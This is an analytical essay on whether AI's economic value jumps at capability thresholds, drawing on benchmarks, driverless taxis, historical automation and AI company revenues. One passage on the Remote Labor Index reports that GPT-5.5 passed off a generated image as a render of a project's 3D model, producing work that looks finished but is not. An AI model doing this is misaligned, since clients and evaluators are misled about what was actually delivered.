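Both methods start to save money at a win rate of 24%. With one attempt, each further percentage point saves another $3.61. With retries, the saving per point falls as the win rate rises, from about $7.60 between o4-mini and GPT-5 to only $1.10 above 80%. Retries work this well only if a second attempt doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, although an expert who improves the instructions each time could save more than the formula predicts. With either method, a model that always wins saves 76% of the cost, and the remaining 24% pays for the review.

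Whether a firm can stop paying for the review depends mostly on catastrophic mistakes, whose cost Patwardhan and colleagues leave out. If 2% of deliverables contain one and reviewers catch them all, an $86 review pays for itself when a catastrophic mistake would cost at least $4,300 more than redoing the task. If a better model made a tenth as many, the threshold would be $43,000. GDPval's win rate doesn't measure how quickly these mistakes are becoming rarer.

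The tasks are also easier to hand over than most office work, because each prompt contains the whole brief and the model never has to ask a colleague anything. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts by more than half, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closer to unsupervised work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of them for pay. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client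 would accept it, with no partial credit for work that is nearly right.

Each project also has a price, and the freelancers' work was worth $143,991 in total. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, worth $1,720. Those six projects averaged $287 each, about half the average for the whole set, so Manus completed a smaller share of the work by value than by number of projects.

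The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, by mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of freelance projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete.

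The models' success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, which matches the survey by Mertens and colleagues better than METR's results on software. Models still couldn't do some short projects, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

A client might try the AI first and hire a freelancer if it fails. In October 2025, Manus would have saved such a client an average of $7 per project attempted, before the cost of running it. Fable 5 would have saved about $45 if the projects it succeeded on were as cheap as Manus's, and $95 if they were of average value. The evaluation allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, though most attempts cost less. So it is unclear whether trying Fable 5 on every project would have saved money, even though it succeeded six times as often as Manus. A client who tried it only on suitable work, such as logos or simple data charts,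 would have done better.

The client also has to recognise failures. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have been produced from the project's 3D model, which was crude and untextured, but a client would have to open the 3D file to notice. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Stronger models had become better at producing work that looks finished, so a client relying on the AI judge would have paid for many failures.

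### Is either curve convex?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the top score rose by 26 percentage points on GDPval but by less than two on the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. The top Remote Labor Index score then rose by nearly 12 points in about five months. Two OpenAI models show how loosely gains on the two benchmarks are connected. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, outright wins on GDPval rose from 39% to 50%, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows completed projects rising from four to six, though GPT-5.2 used a lower reasoning setting there than on GDPval.

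If value rose faster as models improved, each equal gain in capability would add more dollars of accepted work than the last, but neither test provides a scale for capability. GDPval's savings formula also rules out a convex result when an expert reviews everything, because savings plotted against the win rate can then only form a straight line or a concave curve.

The completion rate on the Remote Labor Index has clearly been accelerating so far, but scores on any test that starts near zero accelerate at first if models improve steadily. From October 2025 to mid-2026, the odds of completing a project rose about sevenfold. Two more rises of the same size would take the completion rate to 58% and then 91%, so the three gains would be 13, 42 and 33 percentage points. The curve would steepen and then flatten with no change in the pace of improvement. GDPval scores have also risen fastest in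 the middle of their range.

Part of the recent rise also comes from a better test setup. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, larger budgets and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Better models still account for a good part of the gain, since Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 under almost the same conditions, though with three times the budget.

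Newer tests have higher scores but attach no prices to the work. APEX-Agents covers tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. The top score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, but on a revised version of the test that may not be comparable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their work at Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the criteria in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Work that meets two thirds of the criteria can save an employee a lot of time only if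 the missing third is quick to find and fix.

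## What happened where machines began to work without a human?

In the tests of office work, someone still has to check what the AI produces. In a few other fields, machines already work alone, so we can see what happened to value and jobs when the person left. For each case, we compare the date when the machine became a useful aid with the date when it could work without a human.

### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

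Driving is the best current example because customers can buy both supervised and unsupervised automation. In 2015, Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road. In 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix.

Those five years don't measure how long one system took to improve, because the two products come from different companies. Tesla is trying to turn driver assistance into full self-driving, and promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Waymo calls that route a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). If Waymo is right, improving driver assistance may never produce a driverless car, so a single curve of value against capability doesn't describe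 this business.

Tesla sells its driver-assistance software as Full Self-Driving for $99 a month, or $1,188 a year. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that three quarters of the cars Tesla delivered in North America last quarter came with it, up from 55% the quarter before. Tesla counts 1.74 million subscriptions worldwide, but Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that this figure includes people who bought the software upfront.

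Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) uses Bloomberg's figures to put the fleet at 3,800 cars or more, which works out to about 130 rides per car per week. The estimate in Herger's title, 4 million trips a month, is nearly twice Waymo's own figure. Waymo's average fare isn't public. If it is $20, each car takes in about $137,000 a year, or 115 times the price of a year of Tesla's subscription.

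Most of that difference comes from how long the cars are in use. The hours in the table are also assumptions.

| | Driver assistance | Driverless taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid per car per year | $1,188 | $137,000 |
| Hours of use per day | 1 | 16 |
| Paid per hour of use | $3.25 | $23 |

The driverless taxi brings in about seven times as much per hour. That figure still overstates the value of the software, because the fare also covers the car, its electricity and its upkeep, while Tesla's customers pay for those separately.

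The remaining difference comes from how long checking takes. At the translation firm, reviewing a translation took a third as long as producing one, and most of the saving came before the firm stopped checking. Someone supervising a car has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking takes as long as driving and the assisted stage saves no labour. It makes driving more comfortable and perhaps safer, but the entire saving in wages comes when the car no longer needs a driver.

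This saving hasn't yet turned into profit. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). At $20 a ride, Waymo's fares would account for about $130 million of that revenue. The division's loss grew from $1.43 billion a year earlier, no doubt partly because Waymo is opening in many new cities. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February based on the rides they expect it to give in the future.

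### The people behind the empty seat

Waymo's cars still depend on people. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are highly automated but not autonomous, because remote staff step in when they run into trouble. Hubbard (2026) analyses the California regulator's figures on this in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state, and its remote team assisted stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides.

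If each of these stops took ten minutes of someone's time, remote help would average 24 seconds per ride. Waymo's cars drive about eight miles per ride, including miles without a passenger, which would take a human driver about half an hour at city speeds. Remote help would then use little more than 1% of the labour that driving would. The true share is higher, because Waymo also pays staff for the time they spend waiting for a car to need help.

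The rate of remote help per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. This matters because the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, and an empty car can get stuck just as easily as one with a rider.

Waymo doesn't publish what it spends on cleaning and mapping. If cleaning, charging and minor repairs took an hour of labour a day per car at $25, they would add about $1.30 to each ride. Human taxi drivers often do this work unpaid, but a driverless company has to hire people for it. The cost of mapping depends on the size of the area, not the number of cars. On Herger's figures, Waymo has roughly 1,200 cars for 330 square miles around San Francisco and 50 for 60 square miles in Orlando, so it has to map over four times as much area per car in Orlando.

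All of this costs far less than a driver, so labour per ride has fallen a lot. The effect on jobs is still small. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo does the work of about 5,000 drivers across more than a dozen cities.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state barred the company from freeways on November 11, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, three of them outside California. Rides on city streets continued.

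Waymo's cars are already safer than human drivers by most counts. The company says they have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than comparable drivers. An independent study by an insurance industry institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The ban makes sense despite this record because California requires proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, which few crash statistics measure.

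AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had already described this unevenness. It argued that a machine must be good enough at everything before it can replace a person, and that by then it will be far better than people at some things. Its example was self-driving cars, which might be excellent at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to be allowed on the road. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, yet its cars keep driving past signs that a road is closed.

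Driverless cars also make the same mistake together. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists five cases on one day in April in which its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars all run similar software under the same permit, so the regulator has good reason to stop them all. The value of driverless freeway rides can therefore fall to zero in a day without any change in the cars' ability.

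The loss to the whole service is much smaller. Waymo had also paused freeway rides from May until the end of July, after the April incidents and others like them. Its California rides fell from a peak of 330,000 a week in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Even if the pause caused the entire drop, it reduced Waymo's rides by only about an eighth. This supports Christiano's view that independence comes in degrees, in this case one type of road at a time.

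### Ninety years to replace the operator

Telephone calls once needed an operator to connect one caller's line to another's. An inventor devised a machine to do this in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why a rich, well-managed company that made its own equipment took so long. Operators made up over half of its workforce, so replacing them could save it a lot of money.

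Part of their answer is that operators' work was tied to nearly everything else at AT&T, including prices, billing, equipment and dealings with customers. A machine that connected calls was of little use until AT&T had adapted the machine and the rest of the business to each other. This is the problem of dependent steps on the scale of a whole company. Testing began in the 1900s, so AT&T spent well over a decade on this before its first installation.

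The size of the local market explains the other part of the delay. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 100,000 has about five billion. Large manual exchanges became slow and needed ever more operators, whereas a small town could manage with one switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross find that automatic switching paid only in larger markets, so it spread as the machines improved and towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed its spread, but they were too short to explain a delay of decades.

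Each local changeover was abrupt. On Santa Catalina Island, the last place to switch, dial service began at midnight. But there were thousands of changeovers at different times, so operators' jobs declined gradually across the country. In a companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that the switch to dialling eliminated most operators' jobs, but that young women entering the labour market afterwards were no less likely to find work, because office and service jobs grew. Ten years later, however, the women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

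The machine could work alone from the start, but for thirty years that ability was worth almost nothing to AT&T. Any threshold that mattered depended as much on the company and its markets as on the machine.

### Were horses replaced suddenly?

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes the best-known historical case that steady progress can lead to a late, sudden change in his short essay *Horses* (December 2025). He argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and that horses were unaffected for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He makes the same point about chess, where computers improved at a steady rate but overtook the best players within a few years.

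His dates for the horses are wrong. His figure of 25 million for 1920 matches the US Department of Agriculture's *Number of Farms Reporting Selected Kinds of Livestock and Livestock Products*, but that count includes mules. The table uses the yearly figures in Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, also from the department.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Yearly loss since the row above | Yearly rate of decline |
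| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | almost 26 million | | |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.7 million | 3% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 0.5 million | 3% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 0.7 million | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 0.6 million | 10% |

The number of animals on farms fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and a fall of nearly 90% took almost forty years. Farms lost a fairly constant 500,000 to 700,000 animals a year, so the percentage decline sped up only because the total was shrinking.

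Tractors spread just as slowly. Southeast AgNet (2026) gives census figures of about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules. Csorba explains that animals lasted longest in the South because wages were low and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco couldn't keep a tractor busy enough to pay for it. A tractor could halve the running costs of some jobs, but that mattered less to someone with little land. As at AT&T, machines paid off first where there was a lot of work for them.

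Horses lost value gradually too. The average price of a farm horse fell by a fifth, from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40 in 1939, according to a yearbook entry reprinted in *1938* (2013).

Head counts can be misleading in the other direction, because farmers often kept an animal after it stopped being useful. Of the farms that still worked their horses or mules in 1956, two thirds used them on fewer than ten days that year. The work probably moved to tractors faster than the animals disappeared. The figures also leave out city horses, which trucks and trams replaced earlier.

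Andy Jones's argument is partly right. The number of horses on American farms roughly doubled between 1880 and 1915, while steam power and railways spread, so machines did raise demand for horses for a long period before replacing them. The replacement took forty years, which is short compared with two centuries of engine development. But that is twice as long as he says, and a farmer watching the figures would have had decades of warning.

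### Chess after the computers won

Andy Jones says that a chess grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later, with computers gaining 50 rating points a year. On the usual rating scale, a player who scores 90% is about 380 points stronger than the opponent. At Jones's rate, computers would therefore have taken about 15 years, rather than ten, to go from 380 points behind to 380 ahead.

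Matches between computers and world champions suggest a similar length of time, about a decade in which results varied from match to match. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. His successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match against a program in 2002 and lost one in 2006.

People also stayed useful after that. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov described a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two amateurs with three ordinary machines. In a similar event in 2014, teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42, as Kevin Kelly reported in Wired. Those totals don't account for how many teams and computers took part, so they are weak evidence of how large the teams' advantage still was.

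For about eight years, therefore, computers could beat champions but still played better with a person's help. If chess moves were for sale, a buyer who wanted the best moves would have kept paying for a person and a computer together during those years, while a buyer satisfied with moves better than any human's would have used the computer alone. Programs are now so strong that a person can add almost nothing.

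Professional chess players kept their jobs as machines overtook them, because spectators pay to watch people compete. Machine performance can therefore pass human level without greatly changing the value of human work.

### Call centres and breast screening

In customer service, each piece of work depends much less on the others. If a chatbot can reset passwords but can't settle a disputed bill, the company can leave the first to the chatbot and pass the second to a person. Customers usually notice when an answer doesn't help and ask for a human, so they do much of the checking for the company, though they may miss a convincing wrong answer. If every question takes equally long, automating each additional tenth of them saves the same amount of labour. Savings rise faster as the chatbot approaches handling every question only if the last questions take longer. If the number of questions stays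 the same, jobs should also disappear gradually, as chatbots take over one kind of question at a time.

Breast screening with AI has kept radiologists involved by design. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI scored each scan for risk, and most scans then went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

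In the trial, AI cut the number of readings by radiologists from 200 to 112 for every 100 women. Because one radiologist still looks at every scan, the saving could not have exceeded 50%, and AI has already achieved most of that. Removing the remaining radiologist would save another 112 readings, more than the 88 saved so far, but the trial didn't test this. Until a health service permits it, better AI can find more cancers but can save radiologists little more time.

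### What makes a change sudden?

The table compares the cases by the dates of each stage and by the smallest piece of work that can switch at one time.

| Case | Useful as an aid | Able to work alone | What switches at one time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 2015 | 2020, in one suburban area | A city, or a type of road |
| Telephone switching | No separate stage | 1889 | A local exchange |
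| Farm horses | 19th century | Around 1915 | A farm |
| Chess | 1980s | About 2006 | Nothing, for professional players |
| Call centres | 2020s | 2020s, for simple questions | A type of question |
| Breast screening | 2020s | Not tested in the Swedish trial | A group of scans |

The value of AI rises most abruptly where supervising it takes nearly as long as doing the work, as in driving. It rises most evenly where checking takes almost no time and the work divides into independent pieces, as in call centres. Breast screening falls between the two, because AI can replace one of the two readings of a scan without replacing the other.

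The more separate decisions a change involves, the less sudden it looks across a whole country. Individual AT&T exchanges and farms switched quickly, but at different times, because the machines became profitable in some places decades before others. AI could spread faster than telephone switches or tractors did, since nobody has to build a new machine for every small town. Its use could also stop faster, because a company that runs the same system everywhere can lose permission everywhere. If that happens, the people who once did the work may no longer be available to take it back.

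These cases are not a random sample and probably exaggerate how often machines end up working without a human. Horses and chess are famous because the machine won, and fields where people stayed get less attention. Airliners, for example, have had autopilots for generations and still carry two pilots. AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps across many technologies and found that advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. But its search measured performance, and value can jump while performance stays the same, as it did with driverless freeway rides.

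## What do revenues, prices and jobs show so far?

We now know how much customers pay two AI companies, though AI companies don't publish how much of their systems' work goes unchecked. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares, and it added its third-quarter results a week later. Since Anthropic sells little except access to its models, its revenue over time is a good measure to compare with their capability.

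The table's quarterly revenue comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the filing, except for early 2025, where it comes from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The last two columns give Epoch Capabilities Index scores about halfway through each quarter, one for the trend that Epoch AI fits to the best models from all developers and the other for the best Claude model then on sale.

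| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Added since the quarter before | Trend of best models | Best Claude model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 0.37 | | 143.3 | 134.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 146.8 | 141.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 150.3 | 144.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 0.66 | 153.9 | 146.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 2.69 | 157.4 | 155.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 6.82 | 160.9 | 155.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 5.40 | 164.5 | 162.5 |

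The trend rises about 3.5 points a quarter, so the third column shows how much revenue came with each equal gain in capability. Each gain brought more than the last until the second quarter of 2026, and the next brought less. Over the whole period, revenue grew about 2.5-fold for every five points on the index. (The last trend score is an extrapolation, two points above any model on the index at the time.)

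Using Claude's own scores makes the curve useless, because its slope then depends mostly on which week a model came out. Revenue rose by $7.2 billion per index point in the second quarter of 2026 and by $0.8 billion per point in the third. If customers take a quarter to move to a new model, the peak shifts to the third quarter, at $5.7 billion per point.

OpenAI's growth sped up as Anthropic's slowed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes this to new models, price cuts and agents. OpenAI's revenue had grown only 17% in the second quarter, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), so its revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was about $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose by $7.8 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third, so the increase is still growing,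 but only slightly. Part of Anthropic's slowdown may be due to OpenAI winning business.

The two totals aren't quite comparable because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If a cloud company sells $100 of Claude and keeps $20, Anthropic still records $100.

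### Other reasons for the curve

Epoch's trend for the index is a straight line over time, so plotting revenue against the index gives the same shape as plotting it against time. Anything else that grew during those months could have caused the bend in the curve.

The spread of adoption is the most obvious thing that could explain accelerating revenue. If a program that never improves is worth $1,000 a year to each customer, and the number of customers doubles every year, revenue grows by a larger amount each year. OpenAI's consumer business looks a bit like this. In the third quarter, it gained about 22 million paying users, an increase of more than 25%, to reach nearly 100 million, while consumer revenue rose only 20%.

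New customers explain less of Anthropic's growth. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue grew twelvefold over the year to the third quarter, so those customers probably account for about three quarters of it. But adoption can also spread inside a company, so a bill can grow ninefold because nine times as many programmers have access or because each programmer gets more out of a better model.

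Revenue may also depend on computing capacity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss mainly because it bought compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. A company that pays extra for capacity probably has customers waiting. If so, Anthropic's revenue partly reflects how fast it can get chips.

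Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

Revenue may also be rising because sellers are keeping more of a benefit that already existed. In a November 2024 survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI was saving about 1.4% of all US working hours. At average pay, that time is worth around $200 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $4 billion in 2024. Workers overestimate the time they save, as METR's trial showed, and don't always use it to produce more. But even if the true benefit was a tenth of that estimate, revenue could have grown severalfold without any increase in value.

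### Does spending on compute pay back more each time?

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the elasticity of revenue to spending on compute, which is the logarithm of revenue growth divided by the logarithm of spending growth. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 while spending on compute and infrastructure tripled. The other rows use Sacra's figures.

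| Period | Revenue grew | Compute spending grew | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 to 2025 | 12 times | 3 times | 2.3 |
| January–September, 2025 to 2026 | 13 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 |
| Q1 to Q2 2026 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 |
| Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 0.7 |

Until the middle of 2026, the elasticity was well above 1, as Altman's argument for ever larger investment requires. It then fell below 1, but I wouldn't read much into one quarter, especially one that included $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

 

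The high elasticities are also hard to interpret. Anthropic uses much of this compute to answer customers' requests, so higher sales increase spending, just as higher spending can increase sales. It uses the rest to train models it hasn't sold yet. A company that trained large models before it had many customers would show an elasticity above 1 while its sales caught up, regardless of how valuable its next model was.

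### What the best model costs

Prices offer a second test. If the last few gains in capability are worth a lot, buyers should pay much more for the best model than for a slightly less capable one.

Anthropic's list prices seem to rise faster than its models' capability scores. A million tokens of output cost $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1. Epoch's index doesn't yet cover these versions, but their predecessors scored 155.9, 161.6 and 162.5. If the gaps are still similar, the first extra $10 buys nearly six points and the next $30 buys less than one. However, the margins of error for the top two scores overlap almost completely, and larger models cost more to run, which may explain part of the price difference. Token prices also differ from the price of a finished task, because some models need far more tokens than others.

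The premium doesn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days later. 孙 reports that Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a test of complex software tasks, at about a fifth of the cost per task. A firm with a job that cost $10 on Astra could have paid about $2 by waiting less than a month, so firms that paid the $10 were paying as much for earlier access as for capability.

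The price of the top model also hasn't risen as models improved. In 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 on the index. Fable 5.1 costs a third less. If each token has become much more valuable, most of that gain has gone to buyers, and Anthropic has earned more by selling more tokens.

Still, buyers pay a lot to stay near the frontier. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 157.3 in July 2026, higher than any model available in early February. American companies host it on US servers, so data security only partly justifies avoiding it. Yet customers paid Anthropic $17 billion that quarter. Some of that money paid for support, familiar tools and existing contracts, but for some work a lead of about five months seems to be worth a lot.

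For other work, a higher index score is worth little. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In one week of August, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, though Opus 5 scored five points higher on the index. Token counts don't measure spending, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most buyers do.

Using OpenRouter data, Andrey Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that new models gained most of their use within weeks. Some took it from rivals, while others mainly brought in new demand, and many applications used several models at once. Sacra similarly describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as each releases a better model. This quick switching shows that buyers notice small differences in quality, but not that those differences are worth more than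 they used to be.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) estimates that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price raises revenue by only 7%. Falling prices alone therefore explain little of the growth in revenue, unless they lead to new uses that take longer to build.

### Software went first

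Anthropic's revenue rose most steeply just after coding agents improved. Given a bug to fix or a feature to add, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and returns a change for a programmer to review. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of launch and over $2.5 billion by February 2026. Between late September 2025 and early February 2026, Claude's best index score rose by eight points, and METR's time horizon rose from about five hours to twelve across the two Opus models released in that period.

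Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in late May 2026, $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. It grew by about $8 billion a month until late May, $9 billion a month from then until July, and $5 billion a month after that.

We would expect that S-shape if many programming tasks had crossed a threshold at around the same time. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, asks whether demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation or will keep growing exponentially. OpenAI's results make saturation less likely. Its business revenue doubled to about $5 billion in the third quarter, so total business spending on AI rose by at least as many dollars as in the second quarter. GPT-6 Astra was on sale for less than a month of that quarter, so it can't explain most of the increase.

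In programming, agents may have become good enough to be worth supervising on long tasks, which is the first of the two thresholds at the translation firm. People can still be checking the work at that point. There are also signs of the second threshold, where they stop checking, since most of the agents' changes in the popular projects described earlier had no recorded review. As Franzen notes, Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents.

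Spending per programmer could help show whether firms are buying help for programmers or work that AI does without them. METR's returning participants took 18% less time with AI. For a programmer who costs $150,000 a year, that saving is worth about $27,000, so a firm shouldn't pay more than that for assistance alone. If firms regularly spend $60,000 a year per programmer and keep renewing, they are probably also buying work that AI does without the programmer. Some OpenAI researchers use $23,000 of computing in a day, and two days at that rate would exceed the yearly limit, but OpenAI gets its computing at cost and has unusual reasons to experiment.

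Evidence on output is weaker than evidence on spending. In the Faros data, individual output rose, but review time and bugs rose several times faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study on hiring, uses US payroll records. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers held up. Across all occupations, job losses among young workers were concentrated where people use AI mainly to automate work rather than assist with it.

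Most of that fall happened before agents could do long tasks, when AI mostly suggested lines of code, which fits poorly with the threshold view. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hurt junior programmers, though the study partly accounts for this by comparing workers within the same firms. Any sudden drop in jobs caused by unsupervised coding agents should appear in data from 2026, not 2023.

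### The rest of the economy

Outside software, use is spreading slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In the third quarter, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

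These surveys count users, not dollars, so their results can be consistent with a twelvefold rise in revenue. About 11,900 customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, at an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so averaged about $230. Since the United States has around six million firms with employees, a few thousand large customers could multiply their spending without changing the Census figure.

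The share of firms reporting a profit effect in McKinsey's survey stayed flat at 37%. This is harder to explain if value builds up task by task, because each year more firms should go from no effect to a small one. But firms were only asked whether there was an effect, so the share doesn't reflect growth among firms that already had one. Competition may also force firms to pass the savings on to customers, which would leave profits unchanged.

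Studies of workers have found little effect so far. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. It found no effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. Like the study of young workers, this one ends before the surge in AI agents, so it describes work that people did with AI assistance.

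An effect of the current size would be hard to see in national statistics. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP, and many of their customers are abroad. If buyers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, their total gain would still be about 1% of GDP. Reorganisation costs could hide much of that gain, as in the productivity J-curve.

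The index may also overstate how much AI has improved at ordinary office work. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much as its measures suggest. Spending has been concentrated in programming, where results are easy to test.

### Two readings of the same figures

The revenue figures are consistent with two explanations. One is that AI's value jumps at certain thresholds of competence, and that revenue rose sharply while the surveys barely moved because programming has crossed at least one threshold and most other work hasn't. The other is that value rises gradually, and that programmers adopted a useful tool early, as they usually do, and other professions will follow later.

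The most useful missing figure is the human time spent on each accepted piece of AI work. Firms already have data for estimating it, because their software logs who opened a result and for how long. If value rises gradually, spending should rise steadily as checking time falls. If a threshold matters, spending on a type of work should start rising faster when people stop checking it, and staffing should drop soon after.

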